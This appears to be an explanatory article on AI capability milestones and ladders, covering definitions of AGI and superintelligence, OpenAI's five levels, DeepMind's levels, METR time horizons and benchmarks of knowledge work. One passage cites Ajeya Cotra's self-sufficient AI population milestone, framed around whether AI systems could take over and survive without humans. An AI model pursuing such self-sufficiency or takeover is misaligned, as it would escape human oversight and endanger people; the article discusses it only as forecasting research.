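# Milestones on the way to superintelligence: knowledge work, scientific discovery and medical insight as successive thresholds

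## What a capability milestone is and why these three are named

In writing about artificial intelligence (AI), a capability milestone is a stated level of ability that a system either has or has not reached. Beating the world chess champion, which a computer did in 1997, is an old example. Many writers call such a milestone a "threshold". Forecasters and critics of AI often arrange several thresholds from the nearest to the most remote, forming a capability ladder. One such ladder has three steps leading to superintelligence. The first is an AI that can take over a job in knowledge work, meaning paid work that people do mainly by thinking, writing and using a computer. The second is an AI that makes scientific discoveries, and the third is an AI that finds a medical treatment by connecting facts from separate fields.

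### Basic terms

An AI model is a computer program that takes an input, such as a question, and produces an output, such as an answer. Current models learn to do this from very large collections of examples rather than from rules written by hand. Developers combine a model with other software, such as a chat window, to make an AI system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes agents as systems that can act in the world with limited human oversight. An agent might run a program, read the error message, fix the fault and email the result to a colleague.

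A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule. Benchmarks make it easy to compare models, but a high score often overstates how useful a model will be in practice, because the tests leave out much of the complexity of real work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this the "evaluation gap". For example, GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, could pass the bar exam by drawing on a huge amount of training material, but it lacked the memory, reliable extended reasoning and factual accuracy that a practising lawyer needs. The essay *Towards Better Milestones for Monitoring AI Capabilities* uses that case to recommend milestones based on real-world tasks with economic consequences.

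METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, makes its test tasks self-contained and well specified so that they are fair to both people and machines, but most real work depends on earlier conversations and unwritten knowledge. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour task in its tests is therefore best read as two hours of work for a new hire or a freelancer, rather than for someone who already knows the project.

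Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks, but definitions differ. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), uses the term for a system at about the level of the median human on most such tasks. OpenAI defines it as an autonomous system that "outperforms humans at most economically valuable work" (quoted in Goldman, 2024, *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*). OpenAI's bar is probably higher, because people who do a job for a living are usually much better at it than the median person. A system could therefore meet DeepMind's definition and still be a poor accountant, translator and engineer.

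The working definition of superintelligence again follows Genewein and colleagues, who define it as a system that outperforms large, well-coordinated groups of human experts on virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. A program that is unbeatable at Go does not qualify, because it is superhuman in only one domain. Superintelligence differs from AGI mainly in that the system is measured against something like an entire research field rather than a single ordinary person.

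### Ability and use

What an AI system can do differs from what people use it for. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made this point on the Dwarkesh Podcast in August 2023. He said that a chatbot might in principle do everything a company's customer service department does, but the company would still have to work out where to use it and who would check it. Working this out takes time, however capable the chatbot is. The delay between AI being able to do a kind of work and AI doing it widely is the diffusion gap.

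Early labour market data show why the two need separate measurements. Almost a billion people were using general-purpose AI when the *International AI Safety Report 2026* appeared in February 2026. Its evidence, all from before December 2025, showed no effect on overall employment but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in certain occupations exposed to AI, such as writing. These findings are weak evidence of ability, because many people may use a system that can only help with small tasks, and employers may be slow to adopt one that could do a whole job.

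Some milestones deliberately combine ability and use. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, proposed the milestone of a completely self-sufficient AI population. This is a set of AI systems, together with the chips, power supply and robots they depend on, that could keep copying itself indefinitely if all humans died. Reaching it would require AI that has the necessary skills and has also been deployed throughout the supply chain. Cotra expects companies to automate their own production as soon as they can, and she considers the deployment requirement an advantage because it reveals a real disagreement with anyone who doubts this.

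### What a milestone is for

AI improves gradually, and faster at some tasks than at others. A milestone marks one point in this progress as an event that people can date, bet on or write into a rule.

When Patel asked in 2023 when AI would reach something like human level, Amodei replied that "it depends on the thresholds". He thought an AI that could pass for a generally well-educated person in an hour's conversation might be two or three years away, but that AI able to take over most AI research, or to change how the economy works, might arrive at a different time. So he saw no single date for "human level", because it covers several narrower thresholds that could each have their own.

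The wording of a milestone can decide who wins a bet on it. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* (June 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander chose as his threshold an AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gave a 25% chance of reaching it by 2027. A reader replied that employment in those fields should then be collapsing by the end of 2027, and offered a bet in which Alexander would gain $3,000 if that happened and lose $1,000 if it did not. Alexander had forecast what AI would be able to do, but the bet depended on how widely it was used, so AI could reach his threshold by 2027 and he could still lose. His median estimate for the diffusion gap between ability and use is longer than the roughly four years he allows between that threshold and AI that is smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields.

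Contracts can also depend on milestones. As Goldman described OpenAI's structure in July 2024, the board would decide when the company had attained AGI, and its licences and other commercial terms with Microsoft covered only technology from before that point. The limit of Microsoft's rights therefore depended on a term whose meaning researchers disagreed about. *Levels of AGI* (2023), a Google DeepMind paper, lists more uses for shared definitions, including comparing models, assessing risks, setting research goals and giving policymakers clear criteria.

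No single milestone serves all these purposes. Cotra picked self-sufficiency because she studies whether AI systems could take over the world, and an AI that wiped out humanity before it could maintain its own power stations would also destroy itself. Her threshold is of little use to a firm planning next year's hiring, which would learn much more from a milestone based on whether AI can do accountants' work.

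*AGI is not a milestone*, from AI as Normal Technology, argues against treating AGI as a milestone at all. It discusses commentators who hailed o3, an OpenAI model that had learned to search the web and use tools as part of its reasoning, as a kind of AGI. It holds that calling o3 AGI is not crazy, but that the label tells us more about the term than about the model. The objection is fair, because a threshold isn't useful if people can disagree about whether the same system has crossed it and no further test would settle the matter. Narrower thresholds avoid this problem only if their wording decides the ambiguous cases in advance.

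### The three thresholds and where they came from

A drop-in knowledge worker is an AI that can take over a remote job with roughly the instructions and supervision that a human hire would get. For example, a firm might take on an AI as a remote accountant. It would get a login and an email address, read the previous years' books, ask the sales team about a missing invoice, close the month's accounts and flag a payment that looks wrong.

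Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, popularized the idea in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024. In the first essay, *From GPT-4 to AGI*, he compared GPT-4 to a smart new hire who had arrived five minutes earlier and didn't yet know the company. He expected three improvements to turn such a chatbot into a "drop-in remote worker" by about 2027. Models would absorb a company's documents and history, work on one problem for the equivalent of weeks instead of minutes, and operate a computer as a person does. He stressed "drop-in" because companies would have to rebuild their routines to get much benefit from earlier models, but could fit this one into their existing routines. He therefore thought that the economic value of AI might jump. On his account, the system's capabilities would shrink the diffusion gap, though Amodei's remarks about friction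 give some reason to doubt that it would shrink so far.

The example for scientific discovery is an AI that proves an open conjecture, a mathematical statement that experts believe but have not proved. In a well-known recent case, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on November 20, 2026 that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that he found the proof working with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. A day after the announcement, the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that both the statement and the proof were correct.

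In that case, the result is indisputably true, new and important, but the AI's share of the work is harder to assess. Alpöge spent months guiding Claude, while most of the 377 results that OpenAI released in October 2026 came from a single prompt, according to Quanta Magazine reporting cited in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). A discovery-level milestone has to account for the AI's share too. An AI reaches the milestone when it produces new, true and important knowledge and takes the decisive steps itself.

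Companies had adopted discovery as a goal well before these results. OpenAI's five-level scale of July 2024 put "innovators", AI that can aid in invention, at the fourth level. Aiding invention is a weak requirement for such a high level, since a good search engine also does it. Much of the later argument about AI discoveries concerns how much help is enough.

The medical threshold is cross-domain medical insight, which means finding a useful, previously unnoticed medical link by combining facts from fields that do not cite each other. For example, suppose one set of papers reports that a common supplement lowers some substance in the blood. Another set, by specialists who never read the first, reports that patients with a certain disease have too much of that substance. An AI that has read both is the first to notice that the supplement should help those patients, and a trial confirms that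 it does.

This threshold began as a question in the same 2023 podcast interview, when Patel asked Amodei why models that had memorised nearly all of human knowledge had not made a single new connection leading to a discovery. His example was a cure that could be found by connecting known symptoms and causes. In February 2025, an economics blogger reprinted the question in *Dwarkesh's Question*, a post on Marginal Revolution, and added that Patel had reported no good answers.

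No published source seems to present all three thresholds as a single sequence. The closest is a timeline in AI Magazine (2025), a trade publication. It lists reliable automation of business processes as achieved in 2024, AI systems finding new knowledge for 2025 to 2026, and complex problems such as chip design and drug discovery for 2026 to 2028. The order is similar, but developing a drug is a long industrial project, unlike spotting a link between two sets of papers. The three-step sequence is best understood as drawn from separate debates. Aschenbrenner was forecasting what companies would soon be able to buy, OpenAI was tracking its own progress, and Patel was puzzled by something that had failed to happen.

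These different origins make the order of the milestones doubtful. Patel thought that even a moderately intelligent person with so much in memory would notice such cures. In his view, AI should already have managed the medical insight in 2023, before it could be hired as an accountant, yet medical insight is the last milestone before superintelligence.

### Where AI stands in December 2026

AI has now proved some of the most famous conjectures in mathematics. Genewein and colleagues also report that AI ported a program of some 500,000 lines to another language in under two weeks, and that groups of agents propose new uses for existing drugs. At METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found in November that the abilities that matter for AI research were rising fast and becoming harder to measure. The gains are strongest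 where a computer can check the answer. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), and the models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models also struggle with complex real-world tasks, according to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, an episode from before late July. The experiments it covers include a real café and a shop in which AI managers had to deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. A system that helps to prove the Riemann hypothesis before it can dependably run a café is hard to place on any ladder of milestones. What must a system be able to do to cross each of the three thresholds, and do they come in the order listed?

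## How capability ladders are built

Whether a system has reached a milestone depends partly on the system and partly on five choices by whoever wrote the milestone. Take an AI accountant:

- What to measure. A tester could score the AI's answers to set accounting problems, record what kind of activity it can carry out (answering questions about tax, say, or closing the month's accounts), or measure its effect on the world, such as how many firms stop hiring accountants.
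- The comparison class, meaning the people the AI has to match. They could be adults in general, working accountants, the best accountant alive or a large accounting firm.
- How many tasks the AI must pass. It may be excellent at matching invoices to payments and poor at noticing fraud.
- How much human help it may have. An AI that closes the accounts alone has done more than one that needs a person to check every entry.
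- Where the cuts fall. Skill rises gradually, so somebody has to decide that a new level starts at, for instance, the 90th percentile and not the 85th.

Published ladders differ on these choices, and most leave at least one of them open.

### Kinds of activity

OpenAI shared its five levels with employees on July 9, 2024, and Bloomberg reported them two days later, according to PYMNTS, a business news site. In the order that Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) lists them, they are:

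1. Chatbots, which can hold a conversation.
2. Reasoners, which solve problems at a human level.
3. Agents, which can act for a user, over several days if necessary.
4. Innovators, which can help with inventions.
5. Organizations, which can do an organization's work.

Goldman reported that OpenAI defined Level 2 as AI that can solve basic problems as well as a person with a doctorate who has no tools. OpenAI's executives placed the company at Level 1, close to Level 2.

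Each level stands for a new kind of activity, but OpenAI leaves most other details unspecified. It gives a point of comparison only at Level 2, a person with a doctorate, and at Level 5, an organization of unstated size. The published wording leaves open how many problems a Reasoner must solve. The amount of human help also does not fall steadily from level to level, since an Agent may work alone for days while an Innovator, one level up, only has to assist.

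"Agent" is a loose standard too. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, a survey of how researchers use and test the term, point out that it can cover a system that calls on tools, one that pursues a multi-step objective independently, and one that adapts its behaviour over time. If calling on tools is enough, a chatbot that looks up the weather forecast has reached Level 3.

### Performance against people

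*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) defines the levels of Google DeepMind's ladder by percentile. A system reaches a level when it meets that level's minimum percentile on most cognitive tasks.

| Level | Minimum performance |
|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
| Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults |
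| Expert | 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| Virtuoso | 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| Superhuman | Better than every human |

The percentiles refer only to adults who have the relevant skill. A system that translates from Hungarian has to match people who know Hungarian, which is a much higher bar than matching the median adult, who knows none. Genewein and colleagues equate their own median-human standard for AGI with the Competent level, but the two standards differ on specialized tasks like this one. They also liken their superintelligence to the top level, although Morris and colleagues require a Superhuman system only to beat every individual. An AI could meet that requirement in programming and still be outperformed by a company that employs a thousand programmers.

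A second axis classifies systems as narrow or general. AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure, was already a Superhuman narrow system in 2023. ChatGPT was general but only Emerging, because it matched skilled adults at writing short essays and simple code but fell short on most other tasks.

A third axis, autonomy, describes how people and the system share the work. It runs from no AI, through AI as a tool, consultant, collaborator and expert, to a fully autonomous agent. Morris and colleagues keep autonomy separate from performance because people may not want a capable system to act alone. For example, someone learning to drive still needs an ordinary car to practise in, however good self-driving cars become.

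Capability ladders grade what a system can do, not how people use it, but a test of ability can still overstate what most users will get from the system. Morris and colleagues rated DALL-E 2, an image generator from OpenAI, as Expert in theory but possibly only Competent in practice, since most users could not write prompts that produced its best images. Skilled prompting is a form of human help, so the rating depended on how much of that help the tester allowed.

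The largest gap in this ladder is that it does not define "most". Morris and colleagues did not settle which tasks belong on the list or what share a system must pass. They expected the share to be very high but probably not 100%, since people are not good at everything either.

### Degrees of generality

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) divides generality into five degrees, with a score of zero for a system that can do nothing. The first degree covers a single task, such as one game; the second, a group of related tasks; the third, several domains that call on different abilities; the fourth, most human cognitive domains; and the fifth, all of them. This scale replaces a simple split between narrow and general, which puts a self-driving car in the same category as a Go program.

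They score three other properties on separate scales from 0 to 5. Autonomy is the capacity to act without outside direction. Goal complexity rises with the number of subgoals that a system can identify and balance. Efficacy combines how much a system can change its surroundings with how much those surroundings matter to people. Their four worked examples come out as follows:

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
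|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, a Go program | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet equals or beats ChatGPT-3.5 on every scale, so any ladder would put it higher. The Waymo car is more autonomous than Claude but less general, and the scores don't determine which is further along. Anyone who builds a ladder with a single sequence of levels has to decide how much generality makes up for a lack of autonomy, and this decision is usually left unstated.

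The degrees of generality also have a weakness, because they set no standard for how well a system must perform. ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet have the same degree, although Claude was much better at most of the tasks they had in common.

### Profiles instead of levels

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), also from Google DeepMind, drops the single level and divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, each draw on several of the basic eight. Testers give the same tasks to the AI system and to a sample of people, then report the percentage of people the system beats in each faculty.

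The sample must be representative of adults with at least an upper secondary education, which in the United States means a high-school degree. This is a lower bar than that of the 2023 ladder, which compares systems with skilled adults. Few people in such a sample are doctors, so a system could outscore 99% of it on medical knowledge and still score below an average physician.

Burnell and colleagues want to test a whole system, including any tools built into it, because that is what people will actually use. But if the system can search the web, a test of its memory for historical events becomes a test of searching. They propose that the people in the sample should at least have the same tools. They also want an independent auditor and private test questions that a system cannot have seen in training. When they wrote, the available tests for attention, learning, metacognition and social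 cognition had large gaps. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) therefore announced in March that Google was opening a public contest to build the missing tests.

*A Definition of AGI* (2025) similarly measures AI against a well-educated adult, in ten domains taken from the psychology of human intelligence. It describes the AI of its time as highly uneven and warns of "capability contortions", in which a strength makes up for a serious weakness. For example, a system that cannot retain what it learned last week might reread months of correspondence every morning, and a casual observer would think it had a good memory.

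### Numeric gates

In *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, Chojecki (2025) tried to define levels of AI without relying on judgement. The name refers to the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev, who ranked civilizations by the energy they can use. Chojecki scores a system from 0 to 1 on ten axes, including autonomy, generality, planning, memory and economic throughput, and sets a minimum on nearly all of them for each of the upper levels. For example, "Baby AGI" requires 0.75 for autonomy, 0.5 for generality and 0.7 for memory, while full AGI requires 0.90, 0.90 and 0.85.

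A system must also pass tests of self-maintenance and self-improvement. In the maintenance test, it must keep at least 80% of its baseline score for seven days while testers change the software around it and nobody repairs it. In the expansion test, it must find and install a new tool, improve as a result, and lose the improvement when testers remove the tool, which shows that the tool caused the gain.

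For comparing systems, Chojecki combines the axes into one index, a weighted geometric mean:

C = (x₁^w₁ × x₂^w₂ × … × x₁₀^w₁₀)^(1/W)

Each x is a score, each w is its weight, and W is the sum of the weights. Because the formula multiplies the scores, a zero on any axis with a nonzero weight makes the index zero. In an ordinary average, high scores on the other nine axes could offset that zero.

The numbers depend partly on examiners' choices, which makes them less objective than they look. A score of 0.9 means nine-tenths of the way from a baseline, such as a well-tuned AI model, to a target, such as a team of experts. An examiner who picks a weaker team makes the gate easier to pass. Baby AGI also requires a minimum rate of self-improvement. Chojecki gives no figure for this rate, which examiners would publish before each audit. The paper illustrates the scale with synthetic experiments,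 which cannot show whether the gates are set at sensible levels for real systems.

### One system at three levels

Suppose a system performs at the 99th percentile of skilled adults in mathematics, the 95th in programming, the 90th in report writing, the 60th in bookkeeping and the 30th in handling disputes with suppliers. Its level on the 2023 DeepMind ladder depends on the rule for combining these five results.

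| Rule | Result | Level |
|---|---|---|
| The weakest family decides | 30th percentile | Emerging |
| Nine in ten families must pass | 30th percentile | Emerging |
| Four in five families must pass | 60th percentile | Competent |
| A simple majority must pass | 90th percentile | Expert |
| Geometric mean | 68.6 | Between the Competent and Expert cuts |
| Ordinary average | 74.8 | Between the Competent and Expert cuts |

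With only five families, a threshold of nine in ten requires all five. So if "most" means a very high percentage, as Morris and colleagues expected, this system is only Emerging, even though it matches or beats 90% of skilled people in three of the five.

The right rule depends on the purpose. A firm that wants to hand over a whole job should look at the weakest task family, because a supplier dispute will eventually come up and the system will handle it worse than the median worker. A firm that can give disputes to someone else may reasonably go by the majority of families. The average suits neither firm, because strength in mathematics raises it without making the system any better at settling disputes.

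The rule also determines what counts as progress. If the system improved from the 30th to the 50th percentile at disputes, it would rise from Emerging to Competent under the weakest-family rule. Its average would rise by only four points, and its level under a simple-majority rule would stay the same.

Even the score for a single family is an average that can hide failures. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes AI as highly competent in some areas and highly error-prone in others, in a pattern that users find hard to predict. It cites a field experiment with management consultants in which AI improved their work on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that looked similar. A system at the 90th percentile in report writing might be excellent at market analyses and unreliable at contract summaries, and a manager who saw only the percentile would not know which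 reports to check.

### Objections to the ladders

OpenAI's scale mixes how well a system thinks with what it does. Solving problems as well as someone with a doctorate is an ability, whereas acting for a client over several days is a way of working, which many people without doctorates do for a living. The numbering therefore implies an order that the descriptions don't guarantee. In OpenAI's defence, a customer may care more about whether a product can work unsupervised for days than about its performance percentile. The 2023 DeepMind ladder covers both concerns by rating autonomy on a separate axis, but this leaves it without a single number to announce.

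The upper levels may also describe superintelligence already. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses that word for intellects that greatly outperform the best human minds across many general fields, including systems that do so by combining many smaller intelligences. Level 5, AI that does an organization's work, sounds like such a system, and Level 4 might qualify if the AI invents what no person could. But whether Level 5 qualifies depends on the kind of organization, which OpenAI never specified. A system that ran a grocery shop as well as its present staff would not be superintelligent. One that did all the work of a large pharmaceutical company would come much closer, although it would still only match the company's performance. Level 5 covers both systems, so it is too broad to be a useful threshold.

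Some researchers reject generality as a target. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, argue that human intelligence looks general only because people do not notice their own limitations. For example, Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the greatest chess player of all time, is weak by the standard of modern chess programs. They add that a system with limited resources does better by concentrating on some tasks than by attempting all of them. They propose replacing AGI as the goal with AI that can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans do, and can also do things humans cannot. They would measure it by how fast it learns new tasks.

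Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They argue that the brain is general because it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people never have enough of these, so they can handle only a tiny share of all possible problems.

That answer is probably right about brains, but it barely weakens the case for the ladders. Morris and colleagues grade systems on tasks that people do, a far smaller set than everything computable, so their levels may be reachable even if mastering every computable task is impossible. The proposed replacement also requires someone to decide which tasks are important, so it has the same problem of choosing a task list. The argument better supports measuring how quickly a system learns, which an employer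 may well care about more than what the system knows on its first day.

### What makes a definition good

Goldfeder and colleagues set three tests for a definition of AGI. The goal must be possible in theory, the definition must be consistent (anything it calls general must really be general), and there must be a clear way to measure progress. They conclude that the Levels of AGI fail the first test and *A Definition of AGI* fails the second.

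*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) uses five criteria and reaches a different ranking. The criteria are whether competent people could agree on a test's result, whether the definition fixes a broad range of tasks in advance, whether it states what role autonomy plays, whether it specifies the comparison class, and whether the rule keeps the same meaning over time. The paper applies them to five families of definition, using one example of each. For the economic family, it uses the AGI definition in OpenAI's Charter, the company's 2018 statement of principles, not the five levels. The family based on learning new skills comes from the AI researcher François Chollet, whose ARC-AGI puzzles are easy for people and hard to solve from memory.

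| Family | Testable | Broad | Clear on autonomy | Clear comparison class | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beating people at chosen tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Economic (OpenAI's Charter) | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Levels (Morris and colleagues) | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| Psychological profile (*A Definition of AGI*) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
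| Learning new skills (Chollet) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

No family scores high on everything. *A Definition of AGI* does as well as any, although Goldfeder and colleagues reject it. They object to calling human abilities general at all, while Aguilera Briones requires only that nobody can narrow the list of tasks after seeing how a system performs. That requirement is more useful for settling disputes, because it stops a company from choosing the tasks at which its own system excels. The scores are one person's judgement, and the paper acknowledges that independent raters have yet to try the method. OpenAI's five levels would probably score low on the comparison class, because they rarely name one.

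Aguilera Briones illustrates what depends on the definition with the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Evidence from 2024 and 2025 supports this claim only under the first family of definitions. The psychological profile also uses a well-educated adult as its standard, but it requires a match in every domain, and systems at the time had severe weaknesses in long-term memory. Two people could therefore agree on every test result and on the human standard, yet disagree about whether AGI had arrived.

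The criteria do not cover who does the grading. Goldman suspected that OpenAI's placement of itself on the verge of Level 2 was convenient, since it made the company look neither behind its rivals nor alarmingly far ahead. Aguilera Briones addresses such worries in a separate, unscored audit of who wrote the definition, who gains from the verdict, who certifies it, who can check or appeal it, and who may change the rule. A financial interest does not make a definition false, and Google DeepMind's researchers gave some reassurance by placing the company's own chatbot, Bard, at the lowest general level along with ChatGPT. But DeepMind still has a large say over the tests and any revisions of its ladder. The private questions and outside auditor that Burnell and colleagues call for would be a better safeguard, because they would leave a company much less scope to choose a favourable test or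 mark its own answers.

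## Drop-in knowledge work

An employer could test the first threshold directly by giving an AI a job. The AI has taken over a remote job if it does all the work, needs about the same instructions as a new human hire, and produces work that its manager can accept with no more checking than a person's would get. The requirement to do all the work is the hardest to meet. A bookkeeper may spend most of her day entering invoices, but she also notices when a supplier's bank details change and rings the supplier to make sure the request isn't fraudulent. An AI that entered every invoice correctly but missed the fraud would not have taken over her job.

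### Variants of the threshold

People who accept this definition can still disagree about what share of jobs the AI must be able to take over. Some would say the threshold is met at 10% of remote jobs, because that would already disrupt the economy, and others at 50%. Scott Alexander's forecast uses 90%. The definition also needs to specify whether the percentage refers to workers or occupations. An AI could reach 10% of workers by mastering a few very large office occupations, but reaching 10% of occupations would require a much wider range of skills, because most occupations are small.

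A second ambiguity is whether the AI does most tasks in every job or every task in most jobs. Imagine an economy with ten jobs, each made up of ten equally long tasks. One AI can do nine of the ten tasks in every job, and another can do all ten tasks in nine of the jobs. Both can do 90% of the work, but the first cannot take over any job, while the second can take over nine.

The milestone also depends on how much set-up is allowed. Engineers might spend months connecting an AI to an insurer's software and writing rules for unusual claims before it can handle claims alone. If that costs $300,000, it would be worthwhile for an insurer with 200 claims handlers but not for one with two. Aschenbrenner's term "drop-in" excludes such projects. A looser definition allows any amount of set-up, as long as the AI can work alone afterwards.

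Most definitions of drop-in knowledge work leave out cost. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that many tasks are already not worth the cost of running Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest public models. An AI might therefore be able to do a job but cost too much to be worth using.

### From test scores to jobs

Few people have tested the threshold by hiring an AI. Most argue from benchmark scores, and the argument needs three premises:

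- The tasks in the benchmark represent the job.
- An AI that succeeds at separate tasks will also succeed over weeks of connected work.
- The job stays the same while AI improves.

If any of these is false, a system can score very well and still not be employable.

### Whether the tests represent the job

Benchmarks cover a small and unusual part of the economy. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* matches 29 benchmarks to O*NET, the US Department of Labor's list of 923 occupations and their 18,797 tasks. Mercor, which also makes benchmarks, counts a task as covered if at least five test questions correspond to it. Only 924 tasks meet that standard, and 715 of the occupations have no covered tasks. Mercor estimates that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks with little or no coverage.

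That last figure overstates the problem for knowledge work because it includes roofers and nurses. The list of 29 benchmarks is also incomplete, as Mercor acknowledges, and leaves out tests that AI has already mastered. But there are large gaps in office work as well. The benchmarks cover many of lawyers' tasks but hardly any of those of legal secretaries or court clerks, whose work is about as exposed to AI. They cover at least one task in only 21 of 51 office and administrative occupations.

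GDPval, OpenAI's test of expert-graded work products, is meant to sample the economy more broadly, as is Agents' Last Exam. Kan and colleagues criticize both for choosing fields by their share of GDP or from the O*NET list. They argue that people who want to track the strongest models should test them in the fields where those models will matter most. Their benchmark, GDPx, has 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, quantitative trading and law, and deliberately leaves out government and real estate. In late November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the best score, 19.3%, followed by Fable 5.2 with 16.4%. Both models would have scored higher without the safety filters that block some biology and cybersecurity tasks.

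GDPval's approach to sampling is better for judging whether AI can take over ordinary jobs. A bookkeeper does not have to design chips, so a score of 19.3% on GDPx is weak evidence about whether an AI could replace her. But grading finished work products also has a weakness, because a grader can judge the quality of a report but not whether its author could have worked out from a vague email that the client wanted one.

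The method of grading can also change which model looks best. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, notes that the cheaper Claude Opus 5.5 still beats Fable 5.2 on GDPval-AA, a variant in which a judge rates the models' work. On the Remote Labor Index, which consists of whole freelance projects, Fable 5.2 made a gain he calls large and important. An employer choosing between the two models would therefore reach opposite conclusions depending on which test they used, although both aim to measure real work.

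AI has improved fastest at the work that is easiest to test. *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, by the research group Epoch AI, found a speed-up on three measures, mostly of programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers automatically in both fields, so both are well suited to reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for correct results. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up elsewhere. A benchmark made of checkable tasks will therefore tend to overstate progress on the parts of a job that computers can't check.

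### METR's time horizons

METR's time horizon is probably the best-known measure of AI's progress towards real work. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) introduced it as the length of task, in human working time, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. They took tasks from two existing collections, RE-Bench and HCAST, and added 66 new, shorter ones. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do most of the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each model six times on every task and fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the human time.

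The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the AI works, so a model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in a few minutes. METR would treat a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times rather than as one long task.

The best horizon has risen quickly from about an hour in March 2025. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a median forecast of 24 hours for the end of 2026, made when the best model's horizon was about five hours. Within weeks, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new and harder set of checkable tasks, with the horizon doubling about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimization tasks, models now usually match or beat the skilled people who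 attempted the same tasks.

An employer would not keep a bookkeeper who got half the accounts wrong, so horizons at higher success rates matter more. They are much shorter. METR's curve has roughly this form:

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here P is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives METR's results for GPT-5, released in August 2025, as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. Those two points imply that k is about 0.81, which gives the last two rows of this table.

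| Success rate | GPT-5's horizon | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes | METR's estimate |
| 80% | 25 minutes | METR's estimate |
| 90% | about 9 minutes | Extrapolated from the curve |
| 99% | about 30 seconds | Extrapolated from the curve |

METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because measuring it would take many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken ones could ruin the result. The bottom row is therefore only a rough guide. The drop from the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon can also be steeper than GPT-5's. When Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, the best 80% horizon was about 1 hour 10 minutes. If the 80% horizon is five to ten times shorter than the newest 50% horizon of 27 hours, models would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of roughly three to five hours.

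Two reanalyses suggest treating the exact figures with caution. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs to check METR's assumption that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes humans. He found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, examined uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so the true value of a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

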